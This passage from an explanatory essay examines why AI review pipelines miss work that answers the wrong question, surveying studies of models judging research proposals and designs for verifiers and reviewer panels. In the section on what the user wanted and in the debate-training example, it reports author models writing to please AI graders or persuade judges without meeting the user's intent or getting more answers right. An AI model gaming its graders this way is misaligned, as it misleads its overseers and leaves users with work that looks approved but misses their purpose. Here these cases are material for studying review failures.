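Each of the charity's reviewers did its job, but none was asked to judge whether the report as a whole answered the request. Even if the prose reviewer noticed the mismatch, it might not have mentioned it, because its instructions covered only clarity and unsupported sentences.

Dividing the text among reviewers can cause a similar problem. A report with six sections has 15 pairs of sections that could be inconsistent. If three reviewers read two sections each, they can compare only three pairs. The other 12 might include the introduction and the results, where vaccinations are the planned measure in the first but only bookings are reported in the second.

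The claim that splitting work causes reviewers to miss direction errors is an inference from how the parts fit together. Liu's experiment could not test it, because every defect belonged to one of six listed requirements and none could fall between them.

Giving one reviewer all the material can also cause errors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that AI reviewers lost track of content across long papers and their supplementary files, and that this was one of three weaknesses behind most of the incorrect criticisms.

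### Rules that demand a quotation

Some pipelines require a reviewer to support each flag with a passage from the work, as Qiu and Gill's evidence rule did for code. This works for local errors, but a reviewer can't quote an omission, and every line of misdirected work may be correct. The charity's report contains no false sentence, so a reviewer who must quote one has to drop the objection.

That such rules cause many misses is an inference, and one example suggests the problem is avoidable. Kim, Yoon and colleagues required quotations for every criticism, yet one of their AI reviewers still reported an omission. The paper under review described a calculation that could become unstable but no safeguard against this. The reviewer quoted the sentence about the calculation, the matching lines of code and a warning in the software's documentation, then explained what was missing.

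The reviewer could do this because the rule accepted quotations from outside the paper. If the charity's reviewers could quote the request as well as the report, they would need only two short passages, one that mentions vaccinations and one that mentions bookings. The objection that the clinic has no free appointments would need a third source, because neither document mentions them. A rule that accepts evidence only from the report would exclude both objections.

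### Votes that discard a lone objection

A majority vote can undo the benefit of adding a reviewer with different criteria. In the coverage example, two reviewers never look for direction errors, so a flag from the third can never win a second vote. The vote also makes it harder to catch local errors, because the other two reviewers must now both flag them. With the same costs as before, the expected loss per error is:

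| Panel | Act on any flag | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three with the same criteria | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| Two with the same criteria, one for direction | 1.53 | 2.51 |

Under a majority vote, the panel with the direction reviewer does worse than the one without. This follows arithmetically from the assumptions, but how often votes override valid objections in real pipelines is an inference.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues provide some evidence against the case for voting, which is that an objection nobody else raises is more likely to be mistaken. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the criticisms that people had also made, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But among the criticisms they judged correct, they rated 57.6% of the unmatched ones highly significant, compared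 with 63.5% of the matched ones.

Another AI reviewer may have raised some of the same points, so these were not necessarily all lone objections. But human reviewers agreed with one another even less. On average, a second human reviewer repeated only about a quarter of the first one's criticisms, so requiring both to raise a point would have discarded the other three-quarters.

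## How well do AI reviewers judge direction when asked to?

A team could give one reviewer the sole job of judging whether the work has the right aim. This helps only if models judge that well. Researchers have tested this mostly on research proposals, which set an aim and a method before there are results to check.

### Importance, soundness and fit

Asking whether a plan is the right one can mean asking about its importance, soundness or fit. *Importance* is how much the answer to the plan's question would matter. *Soundness* is how well the plan would answer that question. *Fit* is how well the plan serves the requester's purpose.

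Suppose the charity's author had first proposed to text a random half of the people on its list and compare bookings between the two halves. The plan would be sound, because random assignment makes the halves comparable, and its question could be important to a clinic with empty appointments. But the plan would not fit the charity's purpose, which was to find out about vaccinations.

Direction errors are failures of importance or fit, so a model can judge soundness very well and still miss them. SoundnessBench, which tested the aggressive prompt, covered only soundness. Other studies measure different combinations of soundness, importance and fit, often under the single name "research taste".

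### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The correct answers came from experienced researchers.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals, three for each of 45 questions. To get the questions, they started with 93 proposals that people had written for a four-month research fellowship and had Opus work out what question might have prompted each one. They then discarded the vague questions and added some of their own. One question described a defence that scored well on tests but kept failing against new attacks in real use, and asked what research would help.

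Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the results. Four of them read each set of three proposals and scored every proposal from 1 to 5, where 1 meant typical output from a language model and 5 meant something a full-time safety researcher might write. They also rated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

To find out how far to trust these scores, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers who had read the same proposals but discussed them in the other pair. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they agreed:

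| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Discussion raised agreement only where researchers were confident, which was the case in 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. For most of the proposals, then, one experienced researcher's preference was almost no help in predicting another's.

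To limit the answer key to confident judgements, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart. The two proposals could be written for different questions, and no proposal appeared in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

They estimated that researchers would match the key 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they took one score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and compared the two. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

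The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest and was the only one to beat guessing by more than the margin of error.

### How large is the gap?

With 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. One proposal can also appear in ten pairs, so the true margin of error is wider than the usual formula gives.

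Fable 5's lead over guessing is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 19 judges had preferences unrelated to the researchers', the luckiest would typically score about 60% on 92 pairs. But Fable 5 improved when it had more room to reason, which counts against luck. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model gained from extra effort in both formats.

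Newer models have not closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). With 92 pairs, guessing would be unlikely to produce a score under about 40%. A model that reliably scored that low would be picking up on something related to the researchers' preferences and choosing against it.

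The 77% is not a measure of how often researchers are right, because the key contains mistakes too. Suppose that every pair has a truly better proposal, and that the key and the other researchers each identify it with probability *q*, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.77 = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

which gives a *q* of about 0.87. A perfect judge would then match the key only 87% of the time. The calculation assumes that researchers make unrelated mistakes. If they share a mistaken fashion, the key contains it, and a model that saw past the fashion would lose marks.

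Nobody carried out the proposals, so researchers' preferences were used in place of actual results. This is a serious limitation because experts' opinions of an idea can change once somebody tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had researchers carry out ideas written by people and by a language model. After the work was done, scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the people's.

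The researchers also had the advantage of discussing each set with a colleague, while each model worked alone. The result therefore shows only that models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals and felt sure of their answers. Letting models discuss the proposals might help, though in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, requiring a panel of AI judges to reach a consensus lowered its accuracy.

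The researchers had only about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it, and the models wrote at most a few thousand tokens on average. In the transcripts of the researchers' discussions, 17% of the disagreements came from somebody misreading a proposal and 9% from not knowing about earlier work. More time would probably have removed many of these, but it would have helped less with the 23% that came from different predictions, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently.

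The way proposals were selected may have made the test harder for models than everyday review. Opus 4.6 generated far more proposals than the study needed, and AI graders helped choose which ones researchers saw. Weaknesses that a model could easily recognise were therefore less likely to reach the final pairs, leaving differences that people noticed and models did not. This is an inference, since Baig and colleagues did not test models on the rejected proposals. If it is right, a model could score near chance on TASTE and still be useful for rejecting bad plans.

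### The pull of the stated question

Fable 5 did much better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69% on these, which is clearly better than guessing and not clearly worse than the researchers. Because the questions differ, these pairs are the part of TASTE closest to a test of importance.

The remaining 18 pairs contained two proposals for the same question. If the 69% comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, Fable 5 matched the researchers on only about four of the 18. Random guessing would rarely produce so few matches, so the model was probably favouring some quality that the researchers had discounted.

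That quality may have been how well a proposal answered its question. The researchers and the models received the same instructions not to focus on this. But in the models' written reasons, Baig and colleagues found that the question appeared to drive the prediction in 42% of cases where both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% where the questions differed. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

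Giving great weight to the stated question, which TASTE counts as a mistake, could be an advantage in a review pipeline. A reviewer with this habit should notice when a report answers a different question, as the charity's did. The habit would hurt when the request itself is flawed, as in the comparison of two wordings.

Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the probability that a model gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but a team that asks only once would get a verdict that depends partly on which proposal came first.

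Seeing examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. A team that trains its direction reviewer on a manager's past decisions could likewise end up with a reviewer that has learned the manager's favourite methods but not how to judge whether a plan serves its purpose.

### Better designs, less valuable questions

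TASTE combines importance and soundness in one score, but Hall and Myers (2026) separated them in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, and more than 260 of the proposals were usable.

Hall and Myers compared the models' proposals with highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, who had supervised Hall's doctorate, after condensing the papers into proposals. AI graders and doctoral students in American politics read one proposal by a model and one based on a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly (soundness) and which would teach more about something important in American politics if nobody knew the answer yet (importance).

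GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which cannot separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Nearly all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder on design. They had started to look for *natural experiments*, in which an accident or a rule divides people into comparable groups, much as random assignment would.

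Graders found the models' questions substantially less valuable than those in Snyder's papers, even when they preferred the models' designs. A pipeline that rewards sound designs could therefore select a convincing study of a question that hardly matters.

One caveat to the design result is that Snyder had to find the data, run the analysis and pass peer review, while a model's proposal only had to sound feasible. Graders could not know whether the records the proposal relied on existed, or whether its natural experiment would hold up in the data.

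A deeper problem with the result about questions is that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in political science is a meaningful concept. People may value a question partly because a person chose it.

Graders can agree poorly on individual pairs and still share an overall preference. Suppose two graders each favour Snyder's question in 65% of pairs, but for unrelated reasons. They would agree on 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, of the pairs, barely more than the 50% expected if both chose at random. Such graders could compare two sources of proposals, but they would be a poor guide to whether a particular proposal has the right aim, which is what a reviewer in a pipeline has to decide.

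Another way to get around disagreement is to compare models' ideas with what researchers went on to do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. They scored each model by how closely its proposals matched work the same research communities published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities in the literature they cited and the ideas they stated.

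This measures how well models anticipate researchers' choices, which is only loosely related to importance. A model would lose credit for a valuable idea that nobody pursued in 2026 and gain credit for a fashionable dead end. As with TASTE, a model could do badly because its judgement is worse than researchers' or because it is different.

### Predicting which ideas will work

Models look much better when their judgments are scored against experimental results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two methods for the same task, and asked models which had performed better in tests. On ideas in language processing, their system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. The system combined a version of GPT-4.1, trained on thousands of earlier pairs, with a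 tool for finding related papers. Leading models without that training did no better than guessing.

That result weakens the case for treating experts' preferences as the truth, since experts could not predict which idea would win. It also suggests that a model can be trained to forecast results. But the two ideas in each pair shared the same goal and tests, so the system never had to judge whether the goal was worth pursuing. In the charity's case, it might correctly predict which wording would bring in more bookings.

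*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and tests the last two. It gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed each experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported back, and the model decided what to try next. The coding agent was the same for every model, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. Work on a problem ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours in real time.

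Sherburn scored the models by how much computing they needed. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. The comparison used the best attempt on each problem by any of the 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed a little under half the experts' computing. Its cost per run was about one-thirtieth of the experts' average. With only eight problems, the true multiplier could be from 1.15 to 4.37.

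By this measure, the best models have doubled their multiplier about every three months since December 2025. Measured by the quality of their final results, their performance doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The speed at which models reach a given result may be improving much faster than the quality of their results.

In the same month that TASTE appeared, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and a tendency to flatter the user. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

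The faults were measurable, so an agent could learn from an experiment that an idea was bad. This may explain why agents can outperform experienced researchers at finding methods while models struggle to choose between proposals. Trying twenty ideas and keeping the best takes less judgement than picking one in advance. This explanation is an inference, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

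Experiments can also correct a poorly chosen aim, but only if somebody measures the right thing. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the "number-go-up tasks" of safety research, where anyone can check the result, and argues that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. An agent told to raise the charity's bookings could run hundreds of flawless experiments on its text messages and learn nothing about vaccinations, while each success made bookings look like a better measure.

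### Working out what the user wanted

None of these studies is a good measure of fit. TasteVal and the work of Wen and colleagues used a fixed goal. Hall and Myers's test had no specific client, only a general request for an important question. TASTE told its judges to give little weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt.

Tests on real work come closer, because an employer wants something that serves a purpose. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general ability.

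Work can fall below an employee's standard because of a wrong figure, a careless sentence or a misjudged aim, so the overall verdict is weak evidence of how common direction errors are. It does suggest that a model's rank on general tests is a poor reason to accept its work without checking whether it is usable.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more specific complaint in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not that matches the user's intent. These are one writer's impressions, supported by other users' reactions, and not a measured error rate.

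The second complaint matters more for review. If an author model is optimizing for the reviewer's approval and the reviewer misjudges what the user wants, revisions can move the work further from its purpose while the verdicts improve. Similarly, in the debate-training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the author model learned to persuade its judge without getting more answers right.

A model that misreads a request as an author may still read it correctly as a reviewer. The reviewer can compare the request with the finished work, which is easier than foreseeing every possible misunderstanding before starting. But in the mathematics system built by Schmitt and colleagues, the reviewer misread two problems in the same way as the author and accepted correct solutions to easier problems.

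A low score for judging importance also doesn't mean that a model would judge fit badly. Deciding which of two safety projects matters more requires forecasting how AI will develop, and experienced researchers disagree about that. The charity's reviewer doesn't need such a forecast, because the charity has already said what it cares about.

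## How can a pipeline be changed to catch direction errors, and how would one test it?

A reviewer can use what the charity said it cares about only if the pipeline passes it on. Passing it on is one of the easiest changes that might catch more direction errors. The evidence for this and the other possible changes is indirect, because most of the relevant experiments counted local errors and errors of direction together.

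### Give a reviewer the original request

With this change, one reviewer receives the finished report and the charity's request, word for word, but nothing the author wrote about its task. A fresh context already removes the author's reasoning, but the author's summary of the request could reintroduce its misreading.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, came close to testing this. Seven coding models worked on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, and a separate, cheap model then reviewed the work and ran its own checks. The reviewer always had the task description. In some runs its checks followed from the task alone, and in others also from the author's assumptions and claims. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over no review, in percentage points:

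| What the reviewer saw | Benchmark | Task alone | Task and author's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | Terminal-Bench | +6.9 | +5.9 |
| Task and changes | SWE-bench Verified | +6.6 | +5.1 |
| The same, plus a record of the author's steps | Terminal-Bench | +9.5 | +8.4 |
| The same, plus a record of the author's steps | SWE-bench Verified | +3.9 | +6.1 |

Ignoring the author's claims gave slightly better results in three comparisons and worse results in the fourth. With so few tasks, any of these differences could be due to chance. The reviewer also always had the task description, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much the original request helps the reviewer.

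One case shows how a reviewer can avoid sharing an author's assumption. The author had written a pattern for finding dates in a log file, tested it and declared the task finished. The reviewer tried a line in which the date came before the IP address, and the pattern failed to find the date.

Review and revisions together added 13% to 25% to the cost on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified. Withholding the author's summary from the reviewer adds no cost, unless the summary contains something the client said later. In that case, the reviewer should get the client's own messages.

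### Work out which question the output answers

A reviewer who has just read the request may assume the report answers it. To avoid this, one model could read the report without the request and write down the question it answers. A second model would then compare that question with the request. In the charity's case, the first might write "Did people who received a text make more bookings?", and the second would only have to notice that the charity asked about vaccinations.

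Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *claimcheck* on formal specifications, which state what a program or theorem must guarantee in a language a computer can check. A computer can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what somebody wanted. For example, if a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes mathematical statements with a similar fault as "true-but-wrong". A search for counterexamples cannot reveal this fault.

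The test set contained 3,234 pairs of a requirement in English and a specification in one of four formal languages. In claimcheck, one model translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares the two English texts without seeing the specification. Amster and colleagues compared this with a single model that saw both and had the same list of mismatches to look for. The scores average the share of mismatches caught and the share of good specifications passed:

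| Language | One model sees both | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| Isabelle | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Rocq | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Dafny | 88.9% | 93.1% |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, the false alarm rate fell from about 30% to 13%, but the catch rate also fell, from 95.9% to 88.4%. The reviewer had mainly become less strict, since d′ hardly changed (2.28 to 2.34). On Dafny, both rates improved, and d′ rose from about 2.5 to 3.0.

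When the translating model could see the requirement, scores fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, which fits the idea that knowing the requirement biases the description. But in a version where the judge also saw the specification, the benefit shrank as the judge got stronger and disappeared for the strongest judge tested. A team that already uses a leading model may therefore gain little.

*FormalRx* (2026) points out that the translation step can also hide the original error. If the charity's report had opened by promising to measure the effect on vaccinations, the first model might have copied that promise. Telling it to infer the question from the measurements and results might help, though nobody has tested that here. The method requires a second call, and it cannot catch a mistake in the request itself, such as the assumption that wording kept people away from a clinic that was in fact fully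 booked.

### Give reviewers different criteria

Replacing one of three similar reviewers with a direction reviewer reduced total harm in the earlier coverage calculation, which assumed that the new reviewer would find errors the others missed. Software engineers tested much the same assumption on people in the 1990s, with a technique called *perspective-based reading*.

Each reader takes the role of a different user of a document and has to produce something from it. For a requirements document, the tester writes tests, the designer sketches a design and the user drafts a manual. The tester also answers prepared questions, including whether each requirement makes sense given the general description of the system.

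In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tried this with 12 professional developers at NASA in 1994 and 14 in 1995. The developers first reviewed two documents in their usual way. Two days later, they each learned one of the three roles and reviewed two other documents. Two of the four documents were general, describing a cash machine and a parking garage, and had 29 and 27 planted defects. The other two came from NASA and had 15 each. Two graders marked every review without knowing which technique the reader had used.

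The researchers then simulated teams of three by combining individual readers' lists of defects. The table shows the average share of planted defects found:

| Run and documents | One reader, usual | One reader, with a role | Team, usual | Team, three roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| 1994, NASA | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| 1995, general | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
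| 1995, NASA | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

The teams' gains were statistically significant in 1995 but not in 1994. Everybody used the usual technique first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

It is also unclear whether the roles complemented one another. If three readers found defects independently, raising each reader's rate from 24.6% to 32.1% would by itself account for about 12 of the 14 percentage points the teams gained. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from each person reading more carefully.

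Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, examined this directly by assigning 30 students to the three roles, using the same two general documents. The roles did not differ significantly in how many defects the students found, how fast they found them or which ones they found. In each document, students in all three roles found ten defects in common, far more than were unique to any single role or pair.

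Regnell and colleagues ran a simulation to show that 30 students were enough to detect fairly small differences. But the simulation had ten readers per role for each document, while the experiment had five. Even in the simulation, the test was dependable only when one role's chance of finding a defect exceeded another's by 20 to 30 percentage points, which is a very large gap when the average reader found about 25% of the defects. The experiment's result therefore casts doubt on the theory but doesn't refute it.

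Results from other experiments also conflict. Regnell and colleagues list nine earlier experiments on this technique and a related technique. Five found a significant advantage, three found none (one of these compared two versions of the technique), and one was inconclusive. In *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, Ciolkowski (2009) combined the available experiments and found that teams using the technique did better than teams with no set method but worse than teams with checklists. He also found strong signs of researcher bias.

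Some developers have applied the idea to language models. *IACDM* (2026) proposes up to 19 "lenses" for criticising a software design, but acknowledges that the human results give no reason to expect a model to keep 19 of them apart. Giving a reviewer a new job title is therefore unlikely to be enough. A direction reviewer probably needs a task that no other reviewer has, and something reliable to compare the work with. For their second run, Basili and colleagues required each document's general description to be completely correct, so that readers could judge the detailed requirements against it.

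One reviewer could play the charity's director and use the report to draft a decision about paying for reminders next year. The draft would need a figure for vaccinations, and the reviewer would find none in the report. The benefit of such a reviewer is inferred from experiments on people, and the defects planted in those experiments were not specifically errors of direction. If the new reviewer replaces an existing one, the main drawback is that the pipeline misses a few more local errors.

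### Review the plan first

If the charity's author had submitted a plan before analysing any bookings, a reviewer could have objected then to counting them. Shull, Rus and Basili (2000), in *How perspective-based reading can improve requirements inspections*, explain that the usual reason for reviewing early in software is that a defect reviewers overlook carries over into later phases. Ciolkowski, Differding and colleagues (1997) mention reports that inspection saves most while a team is still defining the requirements.

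An objection may also come too late to act on. In one run by Zhang and colleagues, the reviewer correctly reported that a program didn't finish cleaning up after a cancelled task, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the author could fix it.

Plan review is more likely to pay for itself when plans are expensive to carry out. Suppose 5% of plans have the wrong aim, the reviewer catches 30% of those, and carrying out a plan costs $100. Review then saves 0.05 × 0.3 × $100, or $1.50 per plan. If the reviewer also objects to 10% of the sound plans, and each needless objection costs $5 to sort out, review saves money only if it costs less than about $1 per plan. This leaves out the harm from a misdirected report that reaches the charity, which could be much greater than the wasted $100.

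The 30% figure is a guess. The models that Ho and colleagues tested approved most of the weak research plans they saw, though they were judging whether the plans were sound, not whether they fit a request. Since an approved plan can still contain a mistake, someone should also compare the finished work with the request.

### Let one confirmed objection count

A majority vote discards an objection that only one reviewer raises. A pipeline could examine the objection instead, as OSVerify does. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, which filters AI-written mathematics before experts read it. Its "one-sided" aim is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting at most a small, fixed share of valid ones.

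One model looks for errors in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller parts of it. For most errors, it must quote the faulty passage. If the solution misinterprets the problem, the model instead gives the location as "whole solution" and states both what the question asks for and what the solution proves. It can also report that the solution omits something the question requires, but only when reading the whole, since any part looks incomplete by itself. This lets the reviewer report a direction error that no single quotation could establish.

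A validator then examines each alleged error several times and classifies it as unreal, minor or substantial. A single error that it confirms as substantial is enough to reject the solution. Nie and colleagues compared this with a vote among 16 reviews of the whole solution, using gpt-oss-120b for both and allowing a false alarm rate of at most 5%:

| Problems | Catch rate, voting | Catch rate, OSVerify |
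|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify (olympiad-style proofs) | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| FirstProof (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% |

More votes did not close the gap between voting and OSVerify. In a separate test on the Putnam problems, going from 16 votes to 64 changed the catch rate from 41.4% to 39.7%. When each method used about 128,000 tokens per solution, OSVerify caught 86.2% and voting caught 41.4%.

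Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they used for scoring, which inflates both methods' scores. When they set the threshold on other Putnam problems, OSVerify still caught 45 of 58 invalid solutions and rejected two of 50 valid ones. They do not break the results down by type of error, so readers cannot tell how many misread problems it caught.

One proof in Hard2Verify shows why a reviewer needs to judge the work as a whole. Experts had labelled every step correct, so the proof counted as valid. When Nie and colleagues checked it again, they found that it never proved an upper bound that the problem required.

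### Keep "no verdict" separate from "no"

Giving each reviewer the power to reject creates its own risk. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open problem about how much of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the message becomes unrecoverable. Three models from different developers reviewed each claimed proof, and all three had to approve it, which is the "any flag" rule described earlier.

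If a reviewer crashed or returned an answer that the software could not read, the system recorded that the reviewer had not approved the proof. This kept a broken reviewer from letting a proof through, but it also meant that the system could not have accepted even a perfect proof in the 10 of 12 cases where the Claude reviewer failed in this way. The runs finished normally, and nothing in their output distinguished these failures from real rejections.

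In the three cases where the reviewers disagreed, Gemini approved a claimed solution that GPT rejected. A system with Gemini as its only reviewer would have produced a claimed solution marked as correct each time. No expert checked these three proofs, though Xu and colleagues report no progress on the problem.

They conclude that a pipeline should record abstentions separately from rejections, preserve disagreements, and keep each objection attached to the work it criticises. Their system saved useful statements from reviews as well as proofs, and 24 of the 93 it saved came from reviews that had rejected a proof. One of these corrected a proof's arithmetic, and later agents could read the correction as an established result.

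### Send the objection to a person

OSVerify's validator is a model and may share the author's misreading. A person can often check a direction objection quickly, especially the client, who knows what the request meant. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that people benefit from seeing an AI's objection. People judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer, then saw an AI verifier's reasoning and judged again. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier.

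One person realised that an agent had found a list but never given it to the user. There was no independent record of which verdicts were right, so some of the other changes could reflect deference to the AI.

If a model filters the objections first, it should probably judge each one in a separate conversation. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that when an AI judge assessed several criticisms of one paper, its early judgments influenced later ones. In one case it decided that a reviewer was discussing the wrong paper, then applied almost the same reasoning to everything else that reviewer had written.

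The main drawback of a direction reviewer is that people must spend time checking its objections. Suppose that 10 of 200 reports have a direction error, and that the reviewer catches 30% of them but also objects to 10% of the other 190 reports. A person would receive 22 objections, of which three would be right. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 45 minutes, which is reasonable if a misdirected report would do real damage. Each objection should quote the relevant parts of the request and the report side by side, so that the person can judge it without reading the whole report.

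### An experiment to compare the changes

None of the experiments above separates the effects of criteria, model family and access to the request on direction errors. A test could vary each of them independently:

| What varies | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | All reviewers have the same list | One reviewer checks only direction |
| Model family | The author's | Another developer's |
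| Request | The author's summary | The original wording |

This makes eight combinations, or *arms*. Each arm should have the same token limit per output, since extra review can help by itself. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, going from one reviewer to four raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 65.8% with the same criteria. A direction reviewer therefore has to improve results more than another ordinary reviewer would.

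For each task, the researchers would prepare three outputs of similar length and style: one with a local error, one with a direction error and one that is sound. They should edit the sound outputs too, because otherwise a reviewer could score well by noticing signs of editing. Amster and colleagues avoided this problem by including harmless rewrites, which made up about a third of their test set. Some of the sound outputs should be reports based on booking counts, with an open statement that these counts cannot settle the question about vaccinations, so that the researchers can see whether the reviewer passes them.

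How many outputs would this take? Suppose that ordinary reviewers catch 10% of direction errors and the researchers want to detect an improvement to 30%. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (a two-sided test) and want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates and *p* is their average, the number of outputs with direction errors that each arm needs is

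*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.1, *p*₂ = 0.3 and *p* = 0.2, this gives (1.96 × 0.566 + 0.84 × 0.548)² / 0.04 = 61.6, or 62 outputs. Detecting an improvement from 10% to 20% would take 199 outputs.

All eight arms can review the same outputs, so using 62 of each of the three kinds would mean preparing 186 outputs and running 1,488 panel reviews. The 62 direction errors must come from different tasks, because reviewing ten errors six times each would mostly show how hard those ten are to catch. With 62 sound outputs, an estimated false alarm rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so it would be worth adding more.

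A flag should count as a catch only if it identifies the planted error. Graders should decide this without knowing which arm produced the flag, as in the NASA experiment. The researchers should also settle their prompts and thresholds beforehand, using separate tasks. They can then compare a majority vote with acting on any flag, using the individual reports they already have. Testing plan review would take a separate experiment, in which authors carry out the plans that reviewers approve.

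### Planted and natural errors

Planted direction errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. If someone takes a sound report on vaccinations and replaces its results with figures on bookings, the introduction may still mention vaccinations. An author who misunderstood the request from the start would write about bookings throughout, so a reviewer would have no such mismatch to notice.

Researchers also tend to plant errors that they can describe clearly. GPT-5.4 approved only 1% of the research plans in which Ho and colleagues had planted a severe mismatch, but about a third of the naturally weak plans. Unlike random planted errors, natural errors come from misreadings that models are prone to, so a reviewing model may well make the same one, as happened twice in the mathematics system built by Schmitt and colleagues.

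One remedy is to plant the error before the work begins by giving the author model a subtly wrong brief. The model writes the whole report from that brief, and reviewers are then shown the correct request. Another is to keep the same report and change the request, as with the two charities that received the same report on bookings.

Neither method reproduces the misreadings that models make on their own. To include those, a team would have to collect finished work that clients sent back because it did not answer their question, and add it to the test as a separate group. This group would still leave out direction errors that clients did not notice.
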